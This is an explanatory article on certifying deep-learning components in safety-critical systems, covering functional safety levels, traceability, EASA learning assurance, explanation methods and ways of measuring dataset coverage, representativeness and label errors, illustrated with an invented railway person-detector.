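# Explaining data and models in safety-certified deep learning

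## What certification requires and what explanations offer

Deep learning makes software from examples. An engineer sets up a neural network, which is a long chain of arithmetic operations that depend on adjustable numbers called weights. A training procedure then changes the weights until the network's outputs come close to the answers that people have attached to a large collection of examples. The method has outperformed decades of hand-written rules on camera images, so manufacturers of trains, cars, aircraft and spacecraft want to use it.

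Manufacturers have to show that their products are safe. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021) defines certification as written assurance from an outside party that a product meets the requirements set for it. That party, the assessor, is an independent person or body that judges whether the evidence meets the applicable standard or regulation. An assessor can read the code of ordinary software, but a trained network has millions of numbers to read instead. Explanation methods are meant to recover some of the understanding the assessor loses. An explanation is information, in a form a person can understand, about what influenced a model's output or what a dataset contains.

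Railways are a typical case. Driverless metros have run without machine learning since the 1980s (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, 2021). This is possible because they operate in a controlled environment on purpose-built infrastructure. Newer projects aim to run driverless trains on open lines, where a machine must take over the driver's task of watching for obstacles.

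The following example, including all its figures, is invented. A regional train has a system for detecting people on the tracks. A camera at the front of the train takes ten images a second. A neural network draws a box around every person in each image, and ordinary software orders the emergency brake if a box lies on the track. The operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions under which the system has to work, covers daylight and dusk, dry weather and rain, and speeds up to 60 km/h.

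### Functional safety

Engineers define safety as freedom from unacceptable risk. Functional safety is the part that depends on equipment responding correctly to its inputs. A fence along a railway line protects people without having to respond to anything, whereas a detector protects them only if it reacts when someone steps onto the track. The general standard for functional safety is IEC 61508, and its publisher, the International Electrotechnical Commission, explains the main terms in an overview (IEC, 2022).

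A safety function brings a system to a safe state or keeps it there. Its specification covers what the function must do and how dependably it must do it. In the IEC's example, a valve must open within two seconds when the pressure in a vessel reaches 2.6 bar, and it must reduce the risk by a factor of 150. The valve's task comes from the hazard analysis, and the factor comes from the risk assessment.

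The risk reduction factor determines the safety integrity level (SIL), a grade from 1 to 4 that sets how rarely a safety function may fail and how rigorously its makers must develop it. SIL 1 covers factors from 10 to 100, and each further level multiplies the range by ten, so SIL 4 ends at 100,000. The valve falls into SIL 2. If an unprotected machine would kill one person about every ten years, a safety function with a factor of 80 would lengthen the interval to about 800 years, but the accident would be just as severe.

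Some failures are random because hardware wears out. Others are systematic and come from a forgotten requirement, a programming error or a maintenance mistake. Systematic failures were the main reason for introducing SILs. The IEC cites a study of 34 control system incidents in which the primary cause was the specification in 44 percent of cases and design and implementation in another 15 percent. A trained network's errors are also systematic. The same image passed through the same weights normally yields the same output, so a second copy of the railway detector would miss the same person in the same image.

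Other industries have their own integrity levels, from ASIL A to D in cars and from DAL E to A in aircraft. In *Artificial Intelligence for Safety-Critical Systems in Industrial and Transportation Domains*, Perez-Cerrolaza, Abella and colleagues put the rate of dangerous failures for the most critical systems at about one in a billion hours, or one in 114,000 years. They contrast this with the 99 percent accuracy considered excellent in general machine learning. At ten images a second, a detector with 99 percent accuracy would produce 360 wrong outputs an hour. One missed image matters little if the network finds the person a tenth of a second later, so the comparison is a little unfair. But misses tend to occur together, and the network may miss a person in dark clothes against a dark embankment in every image of the approach.

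### The chain from hazard to test

Nobody can observe a billion hours of operation before delivery, so safety standards also regulate how developers work. The usual pattern is the V-model. On the left arm of the V, engineers turn hazards into requirements, requirements into a design, and the design into code. On the right arm, they test pieces of code against the design, the assembled software against its requirements, and the whole system against its purpose.

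In the railway example, the hazard is that the train strikes a person. At 60 km/h, braking at one metre per second squared, the train needs about 140 metres to stop, plus another 8 metres if the system takes half a second to react. Engineers might therefore require the system to detect people at 200 metres, which leaves a margin of about 50 metres. They then derive requirements for the camera, the network and the brake software from this one.

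A trace is an explicit link between two products of development. *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks* (Aravantinos and Diehl, 2018) describes the most common form as a comment above a piece of code that gives the number of the requirement the code fulfils. Writing the comment forces someone to think about why the code is justified. Code that cannot be traced to a requirement may be superfluous or add unwanted behaviour. If a requirement has no code traced to it, the developers probably forgot it. Suppose requirement 123 of the railway system is to order the emergency brake when a box overlaps the track in three successive images. A programmer can write this rule in a few lines and label them with the requirement's number, and a tester can try the rule with two images and then with three.

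### Where a trained network breaks the chain

The requirement to recognise a person at 200 metres is different, because no line of code implements it. Programmers normally write the rules that govern a program's behaviour, but training derives them from data. Aravantinos and Diehl note that training changes a set of values in memory rather than the program itself, and that much the same code could recognise handwriting.

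The aviation software standard DO-178C defines a low-level requirement as one that a programmer can turn into code without further information. A requirement refined to this level would be precise enough to trace and could repair the chain, but Aravantinos and Diehl argue that no such refinement exists for the functions in question. If engineers could break "recognise a person" into exact steps, they could program the steps by hand and would not need a network. In place of the low-level requirements, they put everything that determines the trained result: the training dataset, the structure of the network and the settings of the training run. Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2019) similarly hold, in *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle*, that the data encode the requirements.

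However, a trace to the dataset can easily be uninformative. If the requirement is to find people on open railway lines, every image in the dataset shows an open railway line, and linking the requirement to all of them doesn't justify including any particular image. Aravantinos and Diehl propose an intermediate document, a domain coverage model, that divides the domain into parts. For the railway detector, these might be level crossings, platforms, cuttings and bridges, each in daylight and at dusk. Every image then belongs to a part, and developers can see which parts have no images.

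Tests also provide weaker evidence for a neural network than for conventional code. One test of the brake rule with three overlapping boxes is enough to cover all such cases, because anyone can see in the code that the rule treats them alike. Nobody can see this in a network's weights, so a test in which the detector finds a track worker in a yellow jacket does not establish that it will find the same worker in a grey one. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes this as a coverage problem: developers can link a requirement to training data and test cases and show that single examples satisfy it, but they cannot show that it holds in general. They also cannot expect a network to pass every test, since the tasks that call for networks rarely have a perfect solution.

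Statistics can fill part of the gap. If a detector misses a fraction p of people, the probability that it gets through n independent encounters without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/n. After n encounters without a miss, an engineer can therefore state with 95 percent confidence that the true miss rate is no higher than about 3/n. A function with a risk reduction factor of 150 may fail about once in 150 demands, so supporting it would take about 450 encounters without a miss. The upper end of SIL 4 would take 300,000. Both numbers hold only if the test encounters resemble those in service. They would be meaningless if, for example, everyone in the recordings wore high-visibility clothing.

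A contribution to *Grand Challenges of Traceability* (2017) lists three places where a trace from a safety requirement could end: a "safety cage" around the opaque network, a version of the network that people can interpret, or the examples used for training and testing. A safety cage is conventional protection and requires little insight into the network. The other two require somebody to understand the model or the dataset, and explanation methods could help with this. Developers can also narrow the requirement to what they can show, although this makes the product less useful. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* recommends this option alongside more testing.

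### The learning lifecycle and the W-shaped process

Established assurance methods assume a path from requirements through design and implementation to testing, and they are hard to apply to the much more iterative development of learned components, according to *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare*. Ashmore and colleagues divide that development into four stages. In data management, developers collect and label examples, add artificial ones where real ones are scarce or dangerous to obtain, and analyse the resulting data. In model learning, they choose a type of model and train it. In verification, they check whether the model generalises, meaning whether it performs well on inputs not used in training. In deployment, they integrate the model with conventional components, monitor it and update it. If the model performs poorly in verification, the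 developers return to the model or the data, often several times.

For aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Daedalean, a Swiss maker of flight software, published a W-shaped process in 2020 that combines this lifecycle with the V-model. It is the basis of what EASA calls learning assurance, the planned activities that give confidence in the data, training and performance of a learned model. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) sets out the steps but is not binding. The right-hand column below applies these steps to the invented detector.

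| Step | What the developers do | Railway detector |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements management | Assign requirements to the learned component, as in ordinary system development | Find people at 200 metres |
| Data management | Collect, label and process datasets for training, validation and evaluation | Record journeys and draw boxes around people |
| Learning process management | Fix metrics, candidate models and the training environment in advance | Decide how to weigh a miss against a false alarm |
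| Model training | Train candidates and select the best on validation data | Compare several networks |
| Learning process verification | Evaluate the selected model on separate test data and study its failures | Count misses by distance and light |
| Model implementation | Convert the model for the hardware on which it will run | Compress the network for the train's computer |
| Inference model verification and integration | Check speed, memory use and accuracy on that hardware | Confirm ten images a second and compare the boxes with the earlier ones |
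| Independent data and learning verification | Check that the data match the requirements and that the developers used them correctly | Look for missing conditions, such as rain at dusk |
| Requirements verification | Test against the requirements, as in ordinary system development | Run the train towards a dummy on the track |

The outer steps of the W come from the V-model. The W has extra strokes because developers verify the model once after training and again after conversion, when compression or different hardware may have changed its outputs. Explainability is a separate building block in EASA's plans, and the second report was partly meant to find gaps in learning assurance that explanation techniques could fill.

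### Kinds of explainer

A data explainer describes a captured dataset, including its coverage, gaps, typical and unusual items and label errors. A model explainer shows what a trained network responds to. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019), which accompanied a software toolkit from IBM, makes the same division in its guide to choosing a method. One of the toolkit's data explainers, ProtoDash, picks out a small set of examples that together represent a dataset and gives each a weight. Data explainers had attracted little attention at the time. Of the nine toolkits the paper compares, only IBM's contained any.

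Model explainers can be local or global. A local explanation concerns a single output, such as a detector's failure to draw a box around a person in one image of a level crossing. A global explanation concerns the model's overall behaviour, such as whether the detector depends on seeing a person's legs. Different people need different explanations. According to Arya and colleagues, a regulator wants to understand how the whole system behaves, while a developer wants to know where the model is more or less confident.

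*AI Explainability 360* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2021) describes a case of such needs at a financial institution. Its data scientists wanted to know which features matter most to a model in general, which ones drove a particular decision, what smallest change to an input would alter the decision, and whether similar inputs lead to the same decision. All four questions also apply to the railway detector. The last is close to the gap in testing, because it concerns whether success on one image is evidence of success on similar images.

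Post hoc methods use a separate procedure to explain a model after training. Built-in interpretability means that people can follow the model itself, as with a small decision tree, and this need not reduce accuracy much. Arya and colleagues report that in a competition on home-equity credit, a model made of two three-condition rules reached 72 percent accuracy, compared with about 74 percent for the best model. But credit data consist of quantities that already have names. A rule about the brightness of individual pixels would mean little to anyone, so most explanations of image networks are post hoc.

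A post hoc explanation is separate from the model it explains, so the two can conflict. Arya and colleagues describe a system for sorting customer complaints, where experts judged about 80 percent of one method's explanations of errors reasonable, against 40 percent with an earlier approach. This improvement helps people who have to work with the system, but the ratings don't measure faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computes. An expert can find an explanation reasonable because it matches what the expert would have done.

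### Verification, diagnosis and evidence

How much a wrong explanation matters depends on how it is used. In verification, engineers check whether a component meets a requirement. For example, they might require that the railway detector not depend on high-visibility clothing, and use a model explainer to look for such a dependence. This works only if they have decided beforehand what result would count as a failure.

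Engineers can use explanations to diagnose a failure that has already happened. If the detector has missed a person crouching beside a signal, for example, they want to know whether the fault lies in the data, the labels or the network. An imperfect explainer can be quite useful for this, because a repair based on the wrong cause will probably fail its next test, and the engineers will only have lost some time.

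Evidence generation produces material for the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated context. In European railways, an independent assessor reviews the system and its safety case before approval, as Delseny and colleagues describe. The assessor may rely on a false explanation in accepting the system, and there may be no later test to expose it. An attribution map, which scores each part of an image by its contribution to an output, may therefore be good enough to guide a developer but too weak to support a safety claim.

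The EU project SAFEXPLAIN worked on combining explainability with functional safety from October 2022 to September 2025. CORDIS's *Making AI explainable and traceable for critical autonomous systems* describes its starting point as a "fundamental gap" between safety requirements and the nature of deep learning. The partners wanted networks that were traceable from end to end and whose developers could explain why the networks satisfied those requirements. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center coordinated the project and contributed expertise in computing platforms. The research institutes RISE and Ikerlan contributed expertise in AI and in functional safety, and exida Development reviewed the solutions from a certification standpoint. Ikerlan also led the railway case study, and NavInfo Europe led the automotive one. AIKO's *SAFEXPLAIN* describes the space case, in which a spacecraft uses camera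 images to approach a satellite. The project's results included AI-FSM, which extends conventional safety management to learned components, and a software library for supervising networks in operation.

CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1* distinguishes three roles for learned software: supplying complementary information, intervening in safety management, and performing the safety function itself. The invented detector could fill any of these roles. It could warn a driver who is already watching the track, apply the brake when the driver fails to react, or replace the driver as the only lookout.

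## Describing a captured dataset: coverage, gaps and label errors

In each of these roles, the railway detector can learn only from images that its developers have recorded and labelled. Suppose they have 40,000 images from one summer of test runs. Each image shows at least one person, and annotators have drawn a box around everyone they saw. The developers want to know which situations the images contain before they spend weeks on training, and the assessor wants to know before accepting a test result. Scrolling through the images won't tell them much, because they will see only the situations that were recorded, not the ones that are missing.

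Between May 2022 and May 2024, a consortium of Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis tested data explainers for EASA in a project called MLEAP. The final report, EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), gives the consortium's opinion, which may differ from the agency's. The project used three aviation systems. The first transcribes air traffic control speech, with a target of getting at most 10 percent of words wrong. The second looks for dents and lightning damage in photographs of aircraft, with a target of 95 percent accuracy. The third, ACAS Xu, keeps drones away from other aircraft, and its networks have to reproduce existing lookup tables.

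The project's closing slides, from EASA (2024), define the two properties it tried to measure. A dataset is complete if it sufficiently covers the whole ODD. It is representative if its key characteristics are distributed similarly to those of the inputs the system will receive. A railway dataset in which half the people are lying on the track could be complete, but it would not be representative.

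### Turning operating conditions into attributes

To measure coverage, developers first list attributes, such as light and weather, and the values each can take. *Empowering the trustworthiness of ML-based critical systems through engineering activities* (2022) describes a dataset specification that translates the diversity required by the ODD into such a list, and developers then sample along each attribute. *Dataset Definition Standard (DDS)* (2021) also says that datasets should be traceable to the ODD, and that the recording equipment should be as similar as possible to the equipment used in operation. Footage from a phone held beside the line, for example, would be a poor substitute for footage from the front of a train.

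Some operating conditions are hard to check in an image. Cappi, Cohen and colleagues (2024) address this problem for a system that finds the runway during a landing approach in *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* They translate constraints on the whole system into properties of images, and then into verifiable data quality requirements. Their dataset, LARD, combines synthetic images with real footage.

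The same translation works for the railway detector. An object of height h at distance Z appears about f·h/Z pixels tall, where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. With a focal length of 4,000 pixels, a standing person of 1.8 metres appears 36 pixels tall at 200 metres. A person lying on the track, about 0.4 metres high, appears 8 pixels tall. To cover distances "up to 200 metres", the dataset therefore needs images of people as small as 8 pixels tall, and a short program can check the labelled boxes for these.

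### Counting combinations

Suppose the developers settle on four attributes.

| Attribute | Values |
|---|---|
| Light | Bright sun, overcast, dusk |
| Weather | Dry, light rain, heavy rain |
| Distance | Under 50 m, 50–100 m, 100–150 m, 150–200 m |
| Pose | Upright, crouching, lying |

A dataset can contain all 13 values and still lack anyone crouching at dusk, so developers also need to check combinations. There are 3 × 3 × 4 × 3 = 108 full combinations, and each additional attribute multiplies the number. Combinatorial coverage makes the problem smaller by looking at a few attributes at a time. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) describes it as a measure for choosing test cases. The k-way coverage of a dataset is the share of all possible combinations of k attribute values that occur in it at least once.

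With k = 2, the four attributes combine in six ways. Distance has 12 pairs of values with each of light, weather and pose. Light and weather, light and pose, and weather and pose have 9 each, for a total of 63. If the dataset lacks six of these pairs, it covers 57 of 63, or 90.5 percent.

A dataset that covers most pairs can still miss many full combinations. Suppose the missing pairs are heavy rain with each of bright sun, dusk, crouching and lying, and lying with each of dusk and the farthest distance. Every full combination that contains one of these pairs is also missing. In heavy rain, only upright people under an overcast sky remain, which leaves 4 of 36 combinations. In the other two kinds of weather, 60 of 72 remain. The dataset can therefore contain at most 64 of the 108 full combinations, or 59 percent.

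The percentage also depends on which pairs of conditions developers count as possible. If they decide that bright sun never occurs in heavy rain and exclude that pair, coverage rises to 57 of 62, or 91.9 percent, without any new images. Excluding it may be right, but an assessor would want to see the reason.

Twelve well-chosen images can include all 63 pairs, but twelve images are too few to train or test a detector, so developers need a minimum number of examples for each pair. By the 3/n rule, bounding the miss rate at 1 percent takes 300 encounters without a miss. Repeating the twelve situations 300 times gives every pair at least 300 encounters, for a total of 3,600. Doing the same for every full combination would take 32,400. Covering pairs is therefore more practical, but it is enough only if failures rarely depend on three or four conditions at once. The detector might well detect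 people who are lying down, people at dusk and people at 200 metres, and still miss a person lying down at dusk 200 metres away.

Developers can count such combinations separately where the hazard analysis singles them out. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* describes two related ideas. One is k-projection coverage, which uses domain expertise to limit the number of combinations. The other is to rank the factors first, which researchers have done to generate tests for lane detection.

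Developers can use a pattern search to find where the gaps are, which they can't learn from a percentage. In a pattern, X stands for any value, so "heavy rain, dusk, X, X" covers 12 full combinations. If that pattern has too few images, so does every more specific pattern within it. The search starts with general patterns and reports the most general ones whose count falls below a threshold. EASA's consortium applied this method to the air traffic recordings, which are labelled with the speaker's gender, role and accent. The search found too few women with Italian, Portuguese or Chinese accents. The result depends on the threshold, which the consortium had no automatic way to set. The method was also of little use for the aircraft photographs, because they had few descriptive labels.

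### Attributes nobody listed

All of these counts depend on a list of attributes that somebody wrote. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) gives the example of electric scooters. Nobody foresaw them when many detection datasets were made, so their riders are missing from those datasets and would generally be classified as pedestrians. Such a dataset could cover every attribute on its list and still contain no electric scooters.

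In the railway example, suppose everyone in the 40,000 images wears high-visibility clothing because the developers asked track workers to walk in front of the camera. The four attributes don't include clothing, so coverage stays at 90.5 percent. If the developers add clothing as an attribute with three values (high-visibility, dark and light), this adds 39 pairs, of which the dataset contains 13. Coverage falls to 70 of 102 pairs, or 68.6 percent, although the images are the same.

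Standards offer only partial help in choosing attributes. According to *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024), some may list the type of asphalt because it affects handling, and others may leave it out as too detailed. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2025) states that the description of an operating environment is complete only if no safety-relevant attribute is missing. This condition is correct, but nobody can verify it by looking at a list of attributes. The paper also rejects a single list for all of aviation because the uses are too different.

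*Towards Safer Cities* (2026) tries to find missing attributes by starting from scenarios. It compares existing urban driving datasets with a six-layer description of the driving environment. That description mostly covers the world outside the vehicle, so the study adds a second one that includes the vehicle's capabilities and the scenarios it has to handle. The method is to derive scenarios, examine existing datasets, turn selected scenarios into ODDs, and then identify what is missing and plan new recordings. The study notes that datasets don't make all ODD elements equally accessible, and that networks trained on passenger-car data can transfer less well to a different camera viewpoint. The second problem would also apply to a camera on the front of a train.

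For SAFEXPLAIN, exida Development's *Scenarios catalogue and Triggering Condition* (2025) describes how the intended function should work in specific situations on roads, on railways and in space. A scenario such as "a passenger climbs down from the platform to pick up a phone" involves ordinary clothing, a bent posture and a platform edge that may hide the legs. A list of light and weather conditions would not include these details. But people also have to think of the scenarios, and they may miss something.

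### Maps made from embeddings

Developers can also use a trained network to group the images without a list. Each layer of the network turns an image into a set of numbers, and developers take the numbers from a late layer, often several hundred, as the image's embedding. Images that the network processes similarly have embeddings that are close together. A clustering program can then group neighbouring images, and a person can look at a few from each group and give it a name, such as "people on platforms". Sometimes the images in a group share something that nobody had thought of, such as drops of water on the lens.

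To see all the groups at once, developers project the embeddings onto a plane. Principal component analysis (PCA) keeps the directions in which the data vary most. The t-SNE method converts the distances between images into probabilities that they are neighbours. It then scatters the images over the plane and moves them until the probabilities there match the original ones as closely as possible. UMAP links each image to its nearest neighbours and arranges the resulting network on the plane.

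A two-dimensional map of an embedding cannot preserve all distances. Four images can all be equally far from one another in an embedding with several hundred dimensions, but at most three points can be on a plane. If the four are drawn as a square with sides of length 1, the diagonals have length 1.41, so two of the pairs look less similar than the rest even though all the pairs are equally far apart in the embedding. With 40,000 images the distortion is much greater. Both t-SNE and UMAP prioritise near neighbours and adjust for how crowded each region is, so a tight group and a loose one may appear the same size. The distance between two groups can also change with the settings or the random starting position. Developers should therefore measure distances and form clusters in the full embedding, and use the map only to browse the dataset.

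Even without this kind of distortion, an empty area may not mean that data are missing. EASA's consortium expected a complete dataset to fill a PCA map evenly and tested this on the ACAS Xu tables, which cover all their possible inputs. The map had clear gaps, probably because each input feature takes only 5 to 41 separate values. One component also accounted for almost all the variation, which can happen when one feature has much larger values than the others. The consortium listed checking the scaling as future work.

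A map can also fill up without new information. The project had only 37 photographs of lightning damage. On a PCA map made directly from the pixels, they formed a small cluster and a thin scatter of points, and the consortium couldn't tell whether the photographs were unrepresentative or the space of possible damage was large and poorly covered. It then added 20 altered copies of each original example, which filled in the map. The consortium took this as a sign of better completeness, but the copies contained no new lightning strikes. According to the slides from EASA, the network's activity pattern was much the same for the original and the enlarged data, and the presenters concluded that the network did not learn from the additions.

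Embeddings also inherit the weaknesses of the network that produces them. If a network can't distinguish a person lying between the rails from a pile of ballast, it places both in the same region, and developers see a well-filled region where they should see a gap. A test by EASA's consortium supports this concern. The consortium ran Cleanlab, a software package for finding problems in datasets, on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, using two networks. Cleanlab compares each image's embedding with its nearest neighbours and reports isolated images as outliers and extremely close ones as near-duplicates. The near-duplicates it displayed looked alike when the network had 97 percent accuracy, but included zeros next to ones when the network had 75 percent accuracy.

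The speech recordings caused more basic problems. The consortium compared two identical sets of three recordings, using a measure that should have returned 1. With one network's embeddings, it returned 0.85, 0.88 and 0.66 in successive runs, apparently because the network produced a different embedding each time. Three other networks were more consistent, but none of their layers reliably grouped commands that had the same meaning but different wording, such as "Increase the sound" and "Volume up". The embeddings had no usable information about meaning, so they couldn't help anyone judge whether the dataset covered the right range of instructions.

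Using a second network with different training reduces the risk of a shared blind spot, though many public networks have learned from similar photographs. Developers can also test a map before relying on it. For example, they might remove all crouching people at dusk from a dataset in which every pose is common, then ask a colleague who doesn't know about the removal to find the gap on the map. If the colleague fails, a map of the real dataset with no obvious gaps is only weak evidence that nothing is missing.

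Near-duplicates can also make test evidence look stronger than it is. At 60 km/h, the train covers the last 200 metres to a person in 12 seconds, during which the camera takes 120 images, so the 40,000 images may come from only about 330 encounters. If the detector passed all of these encounters, the 3/n rule would bound the miss rate at about 0.9 percent, whereas counting every image as independent would give a bound of less than 0.01 percent. Developers should also keep all images from one encounter on the same side of the split between training and test data. Otherwise, they test the detector on images almost identical to those it was trained on.

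### Prototypes and criticisms

A person can't look at every image in a large cluster, so developers need a good way to choose a few. Prototypes are examples that together resemble the dataset, and criticisms are examples that the prototypes represent badly. Kim, Khanna and Koyejo introduced a method for choosing both in *Examples Are Not Enough, Learn to Criticize!* (2016). It uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of how much two collections differ:

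MMD² = E[k(x,x′)] − 2E[k(x,y)] + E[k(y,y′)]

The images x and x′ are drawn at random from the dataset, y and y′ are drawn from the prototypes, and E is the average over many draws. The function k measures the similarity of two images, usually from their embeddings, and is 1 for identical images and near 0 for very different ones. The first term is the average similarity within the dataset, the last is the average similarity within the prototypes, and the middle one measures similarity between the dataset and the prototypes. If both collections have the same distribution, the terms cancel to zero. A program starts with no prototypes and keeps adding the image that lowers the discrepancy most.

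Suppose 90 percent of the images show upright people and 10 percent show people lying down. For simplicity, let k be 1 for two people in the same pose and 0 otherwise. The first term is then 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. With a single upright prototype, the discrepancy is 0.82 − 2 × 0.9 + 1 = 0.02, which is close to zero. If the developers add a prototype of a person lying down, the discrepancy rises to 0.82 − 2 × 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.32, because people lying down now make up half of the prototypes but only a tenth of the dataset. A small set of prototypes can therefore leave out the people a safety engineer most wants to see. Weighting the prototypes, as ProtoDash does, would help, because weights of 0.9 and 0.1 would make these two match the dataset exactly.

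Criticisms address this problem. For any image, the program calculates its average similarity to the dataset and subtracts its average similarity to the prototypes. With the single upright prototype, the result for a lying person is 0.1 − 0 = 0.1. A positive result means that the prototypes under-represent such images. As criticisms, the program chooses images with a large positive or negative difference, and avoids choosing several that are alike. An assessor could look through fifty prototypes and fifty criticisms in an hour and get a fair idea of what is common and what is unusual in the dataset.

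The same formula can compare two datasets, such as the training images and new recordings from trains in service. A large discrepancy is a reason to look for differences, but a small one is reassuring only to the extent that k captures the differences that matter, and k usually relies on an embedding with the limits described above. Criticisms also have to be chosen from existing images, so if no one in the dataset wears dark clothes, no choice of examples will include such a person.

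### Finding wrong labels

So far the labels have counted as correct, but annotators overlook people and mistake posts for people. Confident learning, which Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang described in 2021, looks for labels that a trained network confidently contradicts. It works in five steps:

1. Divide the dataset into several parts. For each part, train a network on all the others and let it score the images in the part left out, so that no network judges an image it has trained on.
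2. For each class, average the scores that the networks give to that class on the images labelled with it. This average becomes the threshold for the class.
3. For each image, find the classes whose scores reach their thresholds. If there are several, take the one with the highest score.
4. Count how often each given label occurs with each class found in this way. Where the two differ, the label is suspect.
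5. Rank the suspects and have people check them.

Each class needs its own threshold because networks are more confident about some classes than others. Suppose annotators have labelled four pictures "person" and four "post", and the threshold for each class is the average score for that class among the pictures given its label. The first four have "person" scores of 0.7, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1, so the threshold for "person" is 0.5. The other four have "post" scores of 0.95, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.45, so the threshold for "post" is 0.8. The last picture labelled "person" has a score of 0.9 for "post", which is above 0.8, so it is probably a mislabelled post. The last picture labelled "post" has a score of only 0.55 for "person", but this is above 0.5, so it is probably a mislabelled person. A picture with scores of 0.4 for "person" and 0.6 for "post" would reach neither threshold and would not be counted.

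In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller used confident learning to flag likely label errors in ten well-known test sets, and had people review flagged labels. They estimated that at least 3.3 percent of labels were wrong on average. The share was 0.15 percent for MNIST, at least 6 percent for the validation images of the photograph collection ImageNet, and about 10 percent for the drawings in QuickDraw. Only about half of the reviewed labels were wrong, so the human check matters. These figures are lower bounds because nobody looked for errors among the unflagged labels.

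Error rates like these are too high for safety tests. A risk reduction factor of 150 allows a miss rate of about 0.7 percent. If 3 percent of the labels are wrong, developers can't show that a detector meets this limit unless they check every disagreement between the detector and the labels. Even then, they would overlook the worst case, in which the annotator and the detector both miss the same person, because the test records no miss. A second annotator or a different sensor, such as a thermal camera, might find the person.

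MLEAP's trials show how much confident learning depends on a good network. Cleanlab, which implements the method, flagged 120 of the 60,000 MNIST training labels as suspect, along with 2,602 outliers and 722 near-duplicates. Some of the suspect labels in EASA's report are clear mistakes, such as a 7 labelled as a 4. Others are false alarms, including a correctly labelled 8 that the network probably misclassified because the digit was tilted by about 45 degrees. With the weaker network, most of the displayed suspects were digits that any person could read. The output was therefore mainly a list of images that were hard for the network to classify, which is useful for planning new recordings but isn't evidence of wrong labels.

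Confident learning found no label errors in the aircraft photographs. The consortium had one finished network and no time to train others for the first step, so it ran the tool on images that the network had already been trained on. The tool flagged three images, but in all three the annotators were right and the network had missed damage. Developers who use the method should plan for the extra training runs from the start. They also need a fairly mature network, so the check comes late, when correcting the data is most expensive.

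### Completeness against representativeness

MLEAP's consortium reviewed more than 80 publications and tools, selected about 20 methods for testing and tried nine kinds of them. None measured completeness or representativeness directly. Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues explain in *MLEAP Final Report* that an objective measurement would require knowing the exact extent and distribution of what happens in operation. They also identify more than fifteen factors that influence the two properties and report that no method could isolate even some of them. Methods for classification were reasonably well developed, but those for tasks such as transcription were much less so.

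Some of the measures are also easy to misread. The consortium calculated the entropy of the aircraft photographs, which measures how varied the pixel values are. The averages were close to 7 bits and the highest values close to 8. EASA's report compares these values with an upper limit of 19.6 bits, based on the number of pixels, and concludes that the images are simple. But an image with 256 shades of grey can't exceed 8 bits, however many pixels it has. If the consortium counted shades, as the maximum near 8 suggests, the photographs were close to the limit and the conclusion is wrong.

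Completeness and representativeness can also conflict. In the air traffic data, women speak in 25.3 percent of the 75,836 recordings, although they make up about 4.9 percent of pilots, controllers and maintenance technicians worldwide. Women account for 5.6 percent of the pilots' recordings, close to their worldwide share of about 5 percent, but for 49.5 percent of the controllers' recordings, compared with about 20 percent worldwide. The consortium therefore judged the balance of men and women unrepresentative. The pattern search had also shown that there were too few women with certain accents, and recording more of them would make the dataset more complete but even less representative.

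In the railway example, suppose people lying on the track make up 1 percent of encounters in service. The detector misses 30 percent of them and 0.2 percent of everyone else. On a representative test set, its miss rate is 0.01 × 30 + 0.99 × 0.2, or about 0.5 percent, which is within the 0.7 percent allowed. That figure is right for the average risk, but it hides a serious weakness. On a test set with equal numbers of people lying on the track and other people, the detector misses about 15 percent, which makes the problem visible but isn't the miss rate to expect in service, where people lying on the track are much rarer.

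Developers can avoid the conflict by using different data for different purposes. The *Dataset Definition Standard* calls for sufficient data on every operational situation, and for conditions to appear in their expected proportions when evaluating operational performance. The railway developers could train on a dataset with many people lying down, report the miss rate for each pose separately, and calculate the overall rate using the proportions expected in service. Those proportions have to come from outside the dataset, for example from incident records or cameras on existing trains. If the true share of people lying down were 3 percent instead of 1, the overall miss rate would be about 1.1 percent, and the detector would fail the requirement.

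The consortium recommends combining several methods and applying them before and after training. Before training, the ODD determines what to look for. After training, the network's errors can indicate data that may be missing, and tracing a failure to particular training examples can help developers fix it. EASA's report describes the field as immature and advises using the existing methods "with some trepidation". For now, it suggests asking developers only for a document stating whether they have ensured completeness and representativeness, by which method, and why they chose it. Experts can then judge whether the approach is sound.

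### Data cards

A data card is a structured summary of a dataset for people who did not create it. Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson proposed the format in *Data Cards* (2022). A card covers the data's sources, its collection and labelling methods, its intended uses, and the decisions that could affect a model's performance. For a safety function, it would also need the results of the techniques above and the assumptions behind them. The railway developers' card might contain the following entries.

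| Entry | Content for the railway dataset |
|---|---|
| Collection | One summer, two lines, same camera and mounting height as on the production train |
| Size | 40,000 images from about 330 encounters |
| Labels | One annotator per image; a second checked all suspects from confident learning |
| Coverage | 57 of 63 pairs, with the six missing pairs listed |
| Proportions | 10 percent of people lying down, against an estimated 1 percent in service, with the source of the estimate |
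| Known limits | Everyone wears high-visibility clothing; no recordings from autumn or winter |
| Permitted use | Training and early tests, but no acceptance tests |

The entry on known limits is the most useful to an assessor, but developers have the least incentive to fill it in. It lists clothing only because somebody noticed it. A card is therefore more convincing if people outside the development team, such as train drivers and accident investigators, have looked at the images and added what they found missing.

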